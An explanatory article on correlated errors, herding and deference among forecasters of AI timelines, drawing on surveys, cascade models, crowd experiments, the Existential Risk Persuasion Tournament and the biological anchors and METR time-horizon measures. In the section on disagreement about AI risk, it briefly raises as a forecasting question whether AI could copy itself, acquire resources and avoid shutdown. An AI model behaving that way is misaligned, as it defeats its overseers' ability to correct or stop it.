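# Correlated information and herding among forecasters of AI progress

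## Why does independence between forecasters matter?

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI will be able to do particular things, from programming for a day without help to doing every task that people do for pay. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability is called an AI timeline. People usually state it as a probability by some date or as a median year, the year by which they think AI has an even chance of reaching that level. Nobody can yet score the forecasts that matter most, because the events are still in the future, so readers are reassured when hundreds of informed people expect roughly the same thing. They often read a combined forecast, a single forecast made from many by taking, for example, the mean or median. How much weight such agreement deserves depends on how many independent assessments went into it, and there may be far fewer of those than there are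 forecasters.

Some of the best-known forecasts come from surveys of researchers. The research project AI Impacts has polled authors at leading AI venues since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the size of each round: 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The main result is a forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 round gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047.

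The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both medians are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely.

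Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus enter their own probabilities and dates, and Metaculus publishes a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the community prediction for AGI, on a definition less demanding than many, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Traders on prediction markets such as Manifold buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as a probability. A few public forecasters publish a model or a scenario under their own names. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compared the computing power available to AI with that of the brain, had a median of about 2050.

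### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose 300 people forecast the year in which HLMI arrives. One reads too much into a benchmark, another overrates a chip shortage, and a third misremembers a growth rate. Some of these errors make a forecast too early and others make it too late, so they largely cancel in the mean. But if all 300 also assume that investment in AI will keep growing, and it stalls, every forecast will be too early for the same reason. The mean will be too early as well, and adding more forecasters who share the assumption won't correct it.

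A short derivation shows how much this matters. Let n forecasters have errors that average zero over many questions, each with variance s², and let every pair of errors have correlation r. The covariance of any two errors is then r·s². The variance of the mean error is the sum of all n² variances and covariances divided by n². Of those terms, n equal s² and n(n−1) equal r·s², so

Variance of the mean = [n·s² + n(n−1)·r·s²] / n² = s²·(r + (1−r)/n).

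As more people join, the second part, (1−r)/n, shrinks towards zero, but the first part, r, doesn't change. If r = 0, the formula gives s²/n, the usual result for independent errors. If r = 1, it gives s², so the whole crowd is no more accurate than one person.

The effective number of forecasters turns this into a head count: how many fully independent forecasters would give a mean as accurate as that of the actual, correlated group? Setting s² divided by that number equal to the variance above gives

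Effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)·r).

The formula comes from survey sampling, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work. The result never exceeds 1/r, however large n becomes.

| Error correlation r | 10 forecasters | 300 forecasters | 2,778 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 300 | 2,778 |
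| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At r = 0.3, ten forecasters count as 2.7 independent ones, and three hundred count as 3.3. Even at r = 0.1, three hundred count as only 9.7, and increasing the number to the full size of the 2023 AI Impacts survey adds only about a quarter of an independent forecaster. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range of correlations among human members of a forecasting crowd, citing earlier research. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of AI timelines, and estimating it is a separate problem.

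Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of adding another source can fall very quickly as the set grows.

The formula assumes that every forecaster has the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation. Neither holds in real groups, since some people are plainly better forecasters than others, and two colleagues presumably share more information than two strangers do. The second assumption matters little for a simple mean, because when variances are equal, using the average correlation over all pairs gives exactly the same answer as using each pair's own correlation. If nine people repeat one source and a tenth works alone, for example, the average correlation is 0.8, and the ten forecasts are equivalent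 to about 1.2 independent ones. Someone who knew who had repeated whom could average the two sources instead of the ten people, which would raise the equivalent number to two.

The formula also leaves out bias, a tendency to err in one direction across all questions. If all the forecasters share a bias b, the mean's expected squared error is b² plus the variance above, and adding more people does not reduce b². Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that a shared error passes unchanged through any rule that shifts by the same amount when all its inputs do, including the mean, median and trimmed mean.

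Their own data show an extreme case. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 language models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and measured each error in powers of ten. For the median model, error shared by all its answers to a question made up 90.6% of the variance. Thirty answers from one model therefore counted as about 1.1 independent answers, and averaging them cut the error by a median of 1.7%. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty of them would count as 1.65 independent answers. The same arithmetic applies to panels of experts, but the figures do not, because people are more varied than repeated samples from one model.

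Epidemic forecasting is a closer parallel because separate teams built their own models. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average error correlation of about 0.60 among a selection of models that forecast US Covid-19 cases. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the correlation within a cluster was 0.82. In a related exercise that forecast deaths, the official combination of 28 models had 66% of the error of a naive baseline, compared with 67% for the best single model and 87% for the median model. Combining the models was still worthwhile because nobody could have picked the best one in advance, but the combination was only slightly more accurate than that model.

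### Correlated forecasts and correlated errors

Correlation between forecasters does harm through error correlation, the degree to which two forecasters are wrong on the same questions in the same direction. Agreement itself is not a problem. Two excellent weather forecasters will both predict rain on most wet days and sun on most dry ones, so their forecasts will correlate strongly.

The correlation between two people's forecasts can be very different from the correlation between their errors. If the true answers vary from question to question with variance v, and errors are unrelated to the truth, the correlation between the forecasts is (v + r·s²)/(v + s²). When the variance of the true answers is nine times that of the errors, two forecasters with independent errors still produce forecasts with a correlation of 0.9. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) reports pairwise correlations between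 0.38 and 0.70 in several AI systems' forecasts of financial assets. Part of that correlation reflects the assets and market conditions the systems had in common, so the figures alone are not enough to determine how correlated their errors were.

Error correlation is also harder to measure for AI timelines, because each forecaster makes only one error on a single question, such as the year of HLMI. With no series of errors to correlate, r expresses an expectation about how often two given forecasters would miss on the same side across the ways the future could turn out. When surveys, panels and Metaculus all move to earlier years after an impressive new model, we can see that their forecasts moved together, but we can't know whether their errors did until some of these questions resolve.

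### Mistaking one source for ten

Suppose a reader gives HLMI by some date a 10% chance, and treats one informed person's favourable opinion as evidence that doubles the odds. If ten people give such opinions independently, the odds double ten times, from 1 to 9 up to about 114 to 1, and the reader should be 99% sure. If all ten are repeating one analysis, the odds double only once, and the probability rises to 18%. The ten statements alone may not show which case applies.

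Treating correlated forecasters as independent also makes margins of uncertainty too narrow. If 300 forecasters have a typical error of 15 years and an error correlation of 0.3, the spread among them is only about 12.5 years, because they share part of their error. A reader who treats them as independent divides that spread by the square root of 300 and concludes that the mean is accurate to within about nine months. The variance formula gives the mean a typical error of more than eight years. Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, cite evidence of a similar pattern among financial analysts, whose forecasts resemble one another more than they resemble actual earnings.

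In a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates, and they argue that consistency across "independent methods" strengthens the signal. Later they warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which "can lead to correlated errors". The common shift is still evidence, but it is weaker evidence than three fully independent methods would provide, because survey respondents can read the models and modellers can read the surveys. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Common data therefore do not force everyone to one answer, but forecasters who disagree can still share an error, since forecasts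 that range from 2030 to 2060 can all be too late.

Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) examines how a reader should combine expert opinions that depend on one another because the experts share information. How the reader should treat agreement among the experts depends on why they agree.

### Why forecasters agree

Forecasters can agree without copying one another because they have seen the same news. In the spring 2026 round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the METR time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. All three groups could look up the same starting point, 1.5 hours in April. They differed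 more on when the horizon would reach eight hours, a question that takes more judgement. Experts forecast 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037.

Evidence that several forecasters share can raise the correlation between their errors without making the combined forecast worse. Suppose that 300 people's errors each have a variance of 100, of which 10 is common to all. The correlation r between any two people's errors is then 0.1, and the group is equivalent to 9.7 independent forecasters. If everyone then reads a good new measurement, and the individual part of the variance falls from 90 to 30, the correlation rises to 0.25 and the effective number of forecasters drops to 4. Yet the variance of the mean falls slightly, from 10.3 to 10.1. The effective number drops because each person has become more accurate, which leaves less individual error for averaging to remove. A low effective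 number therefore shows that the headcount overstates how many independent forecasts there are, but it doesn't prove that the combined forecast is bad.

When forecasters share a gap in their knowledge or a false assumption, their agreement looks the same as well-founded agreement until the outcome is known. Averaging their forecasts cannot remove the error they share. Dudley and Eisenberg attribute much of the correlation among Covid-19 models to the use of similar data. Most teams worked from counts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths, and few added data on people's movements or on wastewater. Models that forecast AI from computing power may have the same problem, since Sarma and colleagues find few independent models and few people building them.

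Forecasters can also agree because of how the group was selected. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. People who expect rapid progress have more reason to work at such a company, so the group's errors will tend to fall on one side, even though each member may have thought the matter through alone. Selection is probably not the full explanation, because the staff's experience with AI also differs. Among staff, 59% say that AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Surveying more staff would not separate the two explanations.

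Forecasters can also copy one another. One Manifold market, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, reuses a LEAP question, and its description includes the LEAP experts' forecast of 8%. Traders put their highest probability, 38%, on the range from 5% to 10%. They may have reached that view by themselves or taken it from the description. The price is the same either way, so we can't use it to work out each trader's independent impression, which is the forecast a person would give from the evidence alone, before adjusting for what others think.

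Copying is often sensible for the person who does it. Deference means adopting another person's forecast because that person seems better informed. It can make a novice much more accurate, but it adds nothing to the group's evidence. Herding means moving one's stated forecast towards other people's forecasts by more than the evidence in them warrants. It can become an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and ignore what they privately know, so later choices add no information.

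## When do forecasters copy one another, and what does it cost?

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the standard model of an information cascade. In this model, people reason correctly and have no wish to conform, yet nearly all of them end up copying others.

Suppose people take turns answering yes or no to a question, such as whether AI will be able to run a company by 2035. At the start, yes and no are equally likely. Each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, independently of the other hints. Everyone hears the earlier answers but not the hints behind them, and everyone wants only to be right.

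Ada answers first. She has only her own hint, so she follows it and says yes. Ben can infer that Ada's hint was yes. If his own hint is also yes, he says yes. If it is no, the two hints cancel, and we can assume he goes with his own. Either way, his answer reveals his hint. Now suppose both have said yes and it is Cleo's turn. Even if her hint is no, two of the three hints she knows of are yes, which makes yes 70% likely, so she says yes. Dan has now heard three people say yes, but he knows Cleo would have said it whatever her hint was. He learns nothing from her answer, which leaves him in the same position she was in, so he says yes too, as does everyone after him.

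If Ada and Ben disagree, their hints cancel and Cleo starts afresh. The outcome therefore depends on the first pair to agree. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise they split, and the next pair decides. The probability that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%.

This formula doesn't include the size of the crowd. On average, only three or four people act on their own hints before the cascade starts. A cascade among thousands is roughly as reliable as a secret ballot of five people, in which the majority would be wrong about 16% of the time. With 300 voters, the majority would be wrong less than once in a billion ballots.

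In the 1992 paper, undecided people toss a coin, which makes the crowd wrong more often. With hints that are right 70% of the time, the crowd is wrong 24.7% of the time, because Cleo follows Ben's yes even though it may only reflect a coin toss. Welch's (2023) lecture slides, *IC*, use the simpler rule that undecided people follow their own hints.

The order in which people speak also matters. Suppose that Ada's hint is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Ben now copies Ada even when his own hint differs from hers, because hers is more reliable, and everyone else does the same. The crowd is therefore wrong whenever Ada is, which is 29% of the time. That is nearly twice as often as before, even though Ada knows slightly more and nobody knows less. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that judges in the Sanhedrin,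 the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority. By the same logic, a respected forecaster's AI timeline is most useful to a group after the other members have committed to theirs.

Because a cascade depends on so few hints, a little public information can end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues worked through an example in which each hint is right 75% of the time. Without any public information, late arrivals join a correct cascade 81% of the time. That rises to 86% if an average of one extra hint per thousand people becomes public, and to 98% with ten per thousand. New models and benchmark results regularly give AI forecasters public evidence, so a mistaken cascade about next year's systems shouldn't last long. A mistaken cascade about the 2050s might, because much less of this evidence bears directly on it.

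The model also assumes that nobody has overwhelming private evidence. If a few people sometimes do, perhaps because they have worked with an unreleased AI system, one of them will eventually contradict a mistaken consensus, and others will learn from their forecast.

### Publishing probabilities and reasons

A cascade starts because a plain yes doesn't show how sure the speaker is. Suppose people state probabilities instead. Ada says 70%, and Ben, whose hint agrees with hers, says 84.5%. Cleo will say 92.7% if her hint is yes and 70% if it is no, so Dan can tell which hint she got. Later speakers can work out every earlier hint this way, so the forecast approaches the truth as more people speak.

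Rounding can again stop people from learning from one another. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey, people choose among evenly spaced values between 0 and 1 and try to minimise their squared error. If the only choices are 0, ½ and 1, a person whose hint is right 70% of the time always chooses ½, because its expected squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.3 for following the hint. Nobody learns anything from these choices, and the typical error stays at 0.5. With five choices, the typical error falls below 0.2. But when hints are right only 51% of the time, even 49 choices are no better than three, since everyone stays at or near the middle. One person's private evidence about AI in 2050 is probably weak, so rounding to the nearest ten percentage points may hide it altogether.

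Most AI timelines are probabilities or dates, so a complete cascade is less likely than it would be with yes-or-no answers, but readers can still easily count the same evidence twice, even when the probabilities are exact. Suppose Cleo has no hint of her own and reads Ada's 70% and Ben's 84.5%. If she knows that Ben has already taken Ada's forecast into account, she should say 84.5%. If she treats the two forecasts as independent, she multiplies the odds and gets 92.7%, as if a third person had supplied a hint. Ben can prevent this by giving his reasons, or by publishing his independent impression next to his final forecast.

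People may also copy because research takes effort. In Curty and Marsili's *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game*, each forecaster either researches a yes-or-no question, and is right 55% of the time, or adopts the majority view among 11 randomly chosen people. While few people copy, the copiers are more accurate than the researchers, because each of them draws on several people's work. Once enough people copy, a second stable outcome becomes possible, in which nearly all the copiers are wrong. People gain by switching to copying until it is no more accurate than research, and by then almost everyone copies. The group as a whole is then right about 55% of the time, no more often than a single researcher.

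### Reputation and prizes

Forecasters care about their careers as well as about being right. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how concern for reputation can lead investment managers to mimic one another and ignore substantial private information. In their model, skilled managers get informative signals about an investment and unskilled ones get noise. Managers don't know which kind they are, and employers judge them by their decisions and the results. The model also assumes that skilled managers' signals tend to agree, so a manager who contradicts a colleague makes both of them look less skilled. If they make the same mistake, employers may think both were skilled but unlucky.

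Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the managers will usually herd even without that assumption. Suppose that an investment is slightly more likely to succeed than to fail, and that one manager gets a good signal and invests. A colleague who gets a bad signal, which cancels the good one, still thinks success is more likely than failure. The colleague therefore invests too, because that decision is more likely to look right later, and the bad signal stays hidden. The managers' errors will be correlated even if their private signals are independent. Correlated errors alone therefore don't show that forecasters started from the same evidence.

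Audiences have even less evidence for judging AI timelines. People can't check a forecast about 2050 against the outcome for decades, but they can compare it with other forecasts now. That probably makes it riskier for a forecaster to publish an unusual date. The incentive to stay close to other forecasts should be weaker in a survey that releases only pooled answers.

Prizes can discourage copying. When only the most accurate forecaster wins, a forecast near the consensus has many close rivals, so it is unlikely to win even if it is good. Contestants therefore exaggerate whatever sets their view apart. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) includes both reputation and competition in a single model. Public forecasters of AI may feel both pressures, since a striking date attracts readers and an eccentric one can make colleagues respect them less.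 Their published forecasts may therefore be further apart or closer together than their private beliefs.

Jia, Keppo and Satopää (2022), in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, extended this line of work to experts who report a whole probability distribution. In their model, experts share the same public evidence and each has a private signal. Each expert cares partly about accuracy and partly about being close to the others, and the weight on closeness, here called h, measures herding. Herding experts report central estimates that are too similar, because each leans on the public evidence the others also have, and variances that are too wide, because each leaves room for the others' estimates.

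An example in Satopää's slides on this research shows how large the effect is when herding is strong. The public evidence points to a value of 1, and the expert's private signal, which is twice as precise, points to 0. An honest expert would report a mean of 0.33 and a variance of 0.67. With h = 0.75, the expert reports a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 1.56. Because herding pulls such experts' central estimates together, a reader who compared only those estimates would think the question more settled than it is. The larger variance would also make each expert seem to know less than they did.

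Jia and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment that the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia had collected from professionals. Their estimates of h averaged about 0.19. Herding increased from 1999 to 2007, dropped sharply in the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019. In the European data, herding was lower for forecasts four and five years ahead, which is mildly encouraging for AI timelines. But the evidence for herding is uneven. When the researchers held back some of the European forecasts and tried to predict them, their model beat one without herding on only 45% of 471 forecasting tasks, though it did so on 79% of the 134 tasks where the estimated h was above 0.3.

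Even mild herding can increase a group's error far more than any member's. Suppose the public evidence and each private signal have an error variance of 1. An honest expert weights them equally, so their forecast has an error variance of 0.50. Averaging the forecasts of a very large group cancels the private errors and leaves only the public one, so the mean has an error variance of 0.25. With h = 0.19, the model's weight on the public evidence rises from 0.50 to 1/(0.81 + 1) = 0.55. Each expert's error variance increases by about 1%, to 0.506, which they would hardly notice in their own record, but the group's increases by 22%, to 0.305. The correlation between experts' errors rises from 0.50 to 0.60, which lowers the maximum effective number of forecasters from 2 to 1.7.

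### Experiments in which people see others' estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. Groups of 12 answered six factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. Each student gave five estimates per question and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, students saw the group's average, every member's estimate, or nothing, depending on the question.

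When students saw what others had said, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become more accurate. The true answer tended to end up near the edge of the narrower range of estimates, or outside it, where someone relying on the group would be less likely to look.

Seeing the others still helped the individual students. For any set of estimates,

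average squared error of individuals = squared error of their mean + variance of their estimates.

If the variance of the forecasts falls and the mean stays the same, individual forecasters are more accurate on average. That gain comes from reducing their disagreement, which was a useful sign of how uncertain the group's answer was.

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola replied that the effect depends on who sees whose estimates. They put 1,360 people into groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities, such as the calories in a dish, and then to revise their estimates twice. In decentralised groups, each person saw the average estimate of a few peers, and everyone had the same number of peers. In centralised groups, one person saw the average estimate of all the others, who saw only that person's estimate. Members of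 control groups saw no one else's estimates.

In the decentralised groups, the estimates converged and their mean became more accurate because people with better first estimates tended to revise them less. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 100, 140 and 180. If each moves halfway towards the average of the other two, they end up at 130, 140 and 150, and the mean stays at 140. If the person who said 100 doesn't move, the mean falls to 130. In the centralised groups, estimates moved towards the central person's, so the mean improved only when this shifted it towards the truth.

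Centralisation can't explain why the two experiments disagree, because the Zurich students saw either everyone's estimates or an average that counted everyone equally. The experiments used different questions, and Lorenz and colleagues had 12 groups while Becker and colleagues had 34, so Lorenz and colleagues could more easily have missed a modest improvement. Both results are compatible with the mechanism Becker and colleagues propose, in which influence helps to the extent that the people who hold firm know more. Researchers can check whether they do when the question is about calories, but not yet when it is about AI timelines, where a person may hold firm because of better evidence, a public commitment or stubbornness.

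### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct test of how forecasters influence one another's forecasts about AI was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that 169 superforecasters and experts forecast catastrophic risks over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants worked alone at first, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's work.

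The institute found little convergence between the two groups, although months of this should have brought them together if people herded readily. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The groups disagreed about AI more than about any other subject. They also forecast when a single system would pass a demanding Turing test and meet three other standards, including learning a difficult video game quickly. The median superforecaster said 2060, and the median expert, counting experts in all fields, said 2046. The median probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists was 20.5% among superforecasters and 45.5% among experts.

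Few experts chose to forecast the AI questions, so a few with strong views could account for part of the apparent stalemate with the superforecasters. In the tournament, five AI experts gave a median probability of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. In a later survey, which offered no reward for accuracy, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5%. The superforecasters' median barely changed, from 2.75% in the tournament to 3% in the survey.

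Participants who resisted the other side's arguments were not necessarily thinking independently. One team's written summary recommended deferring somewhat to well-known forecasters of AI and to the Metaculus community prediction. A team member who did so would have used an outside forecast that other teams could also have used, and disagreement between experts and superforecasters would not reveal this. The tournament is good evidence against strong herding between the two groups but much weaker evidence about herding within each group, because its members had worked together before the mixed teams formed.

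The institute then studied why the disagreement had lasted. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, questioned one another and looked for events that would change their minds. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

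Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the participants had misunderstood one another or failed to engage. The participants also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. The researchers looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the sceptics and the concerned group closer together. The best of these was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but even the answer to that would be expected to close only a small part of the gap. The groups were much closer about the distant future. For a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

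Much of the remaining disagreement reflected different general expectations about how the world works. The sceptics expected change to be slow and wanted strong evidence before accepting an extraordinary claim. The concerned participants found it natural that something more capable than people would displace them.

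## Which people, models and measurements do AI forecasters share?

One team in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recommended deferring somewhat to well-known forecasters of AI. In 2022 the researcher Sam Clarke suspected that such deference was common. Many people would give a median year for advanced AI, but Clarke thought only a small fraction had done the work needed to form an independent impression, and noticed that people seldom explained how they had arrived at their dates. Clarke argued that if deference was common, people were adjusting to one another's forecasts as if each were a separate assessment, when all their knowledge might come from the same ten or so people.

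Clarke gave the number ten as an example, without having counted. The suggested remedy was for people to say whom they were deferring to, and how. A forecast of "2040" with no explanation could come from months of research or a conversation over lunch. A listener learns much more from someone who explains that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into a published model, got 2030, and aren't sure they accept all its assumptions.

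Ten sources might still be plenty, depending on how evenly people follow them. Suppose everyone in a large group copies one of ten people, and a share wᵢ of the group copies person i. The group's mean is then a weighted average of ten forecasts. If the ten have equal error variances and every pair has error correlation r, then

Effective number = 1 / (r + (1−r)·Σwᵢ²).

If ten people have equal followings and independent errors, the sum of squared shares is 0.1 and the effective number is 10. If 40% of the group instead copies one person and the other nine split the rest equally, the sum is 0.2 and the effective number falls to 5. If the ten people's errors also have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they talk to one another, the effective number falls to 2.3.

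### The deference survey

In October 2022, Clarke and a co-author surveyed users of two online forums where people often discuss the risks of advanced AI. They asked respondents to name, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The survey was open to anyone, and 91 people responded.

Respondents' own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Four more people followed, well ahead of everyone below them: Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*; the alignment researcher Paul Christiano; Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); and Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little, but not the overall picture. Neither Metaculus nor the surveys of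 AI researchers were among the leading answers.

The authors then grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's 2020 model in one cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo in his own. The five most-named individuals therefore fall into three clusters. The authors called this just one reasonable way to group them.

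The large share who named themselves is hard to interpret, though it looks like evidence against Clarke's suspicion. As the survey write-up acknowledged, the boundary between deferring and having an independent impression is vague, and respondents may have drawn it in different places. Someone who spends an hour checking one assumption in Cotra's model could reasonably name either Cotra or themselves. People may also like to think they have worked things out for themselves. One forum member, who thought they had probably named themselves, later described their view as largely a mix of other people's forecasts and the mood of the people around them, with Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates having "trickled down".

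The authors listed other limits. The respondents were volunteers and probably didn't represent the forums' users, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on AI timelines. They were also asked to rank names but not to say how much weight they gave each one, so someone who relied entirely on Cotra could give the same answer as someone who gave Cotra slightly more weight than several others. The survey is now four years old, and people have probably changed whom they follow.

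The survey also traced deference back only one step. If some respondents defer to Kokotajlo and Kokotajlo defers to someone else, the tally counts two separate sources even though they partly overlap. Kokotajlo openly deferred to others in 2026 when estimating how fast AI's effect on programming was growing. Surveys of Anthropic staff pointed to a doubling time of about three and a half months, but Kokotajlo used five, partly out of deference to two other forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for comments on Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* A forecast that already takes account of three other forecasters' objections is less independent of theirs than it looks, although reviewers catch mistakes and thanking them doesn't show that anyone copied a date.

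One forum commenter said they tried to avoid starting a cascade of deference by stating probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to others. They found that view hard to separate from deference because it came from talking to many people.

The same people also appear in several places. Cotra wrote a famous model and also entered an AI forecasting competition that combined its entrants' forecasts. According to AI Prophecy Index's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra placed third of 413. Cotra and Greenblatt are both on the staff list of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and publishes the field's best-known measurement, the METR time horizon.

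### Biological anchors

Cotra's prominence in 2022 probably owed much to the 2020 model, usually called biological anchors, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains. The model starts with an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. This is used to estimate how much computation it would take, with present methods, to train a neural network that does as much. That amount is enormous, but it falls over time as researchers find more efficient algorithms. Meanwhile, the amount of computation someone could afford for training rises, because computation gets cheaper, the economy grows and AI takes a larger share of investment. The forecast is the year when someone could first afford the computation required.

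People could reuse this model by keeping its structure and changing one input. Kokotajlo praised it and, according to one critic, kept most of it but replaced its brain-based estimate of the computation AGI would need with his own. Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, later built a model that shared several components with it.

Changing one input to a forecast gives a new date but doesn't correct errors in the other inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with later estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Both forecasters were close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computation, but they expected algorithmic progress to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra's estimate came mainly from one paper, which tracked how efficiently researchers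 could match a single image-recognition system, AlexNet.

That error matters because "effective compute" is the product of computing power and efficiency. According to Epoch AI's figures, computing power for the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows almost elevenfold a year and increases a millionfold in just under six years. If efficiency improved by only 30% a year, the same increase would take about nine years. Someone who compared the two models before better data existed could have taken their agreement on algorithmic progress as confirmation.

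A reader of the retrospective suggested a different explanation, that social pressure may have more or less settled which date would sound reasonable, and forecasters with a better figure for algorithmic progress would have adjusted other inputs to compensate. That would be herding on the answer, whereas the first explanation is a shared mistake about an input. The comparison can't rule out such herding, but if forecasters had been adjusting their inputs to reach an acceptable date, one might expect several inputs to be somewhat off, and the main ones other than algorithmic progress were close.

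### How the METR time horizon became an anchor

Biological anchors relied on a quantity nobody could observe, the computation needed to match a brain, whereas forecasters could look up the METR time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, then gives AI models the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which that curve crosses 50%.

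In a January note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors gave the long-run trend as one doubling every six to seven months. Extending that trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives tasks of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. The extrapolation is easy and the units are familiar, which probably explains much of the measure's appeal. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes days when the whole tech world seems to be waiting for the latest update to the measure's graph.

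Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the measure this way. Greenblatt expected the horizon to double every 170 days, which put 80% success on month-long tasks about four years away. That was slower progress than Greenblatt had thought plausible at the start of 2025, so Greenblatt lowered the probability of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. One commenter was struck by "how much we're all focusing on" METR's work. The commenter thought the focus made sense because there was no better data to extrapolate from, but warned that it was only one data set.

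The published model behind *AI 2027* also used METR's trend. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes the original description, in which the first method extends the trend until AI can do any coding task that the best engineers do. But one of the scenario's authors has said that they had formed their views, and mostly finished writing, before METR published the graph, so it justified dates they already held. Two forecasts that cite the same graph may therefore depend on it less than they appear to, although later revisions to both will probably follow it.

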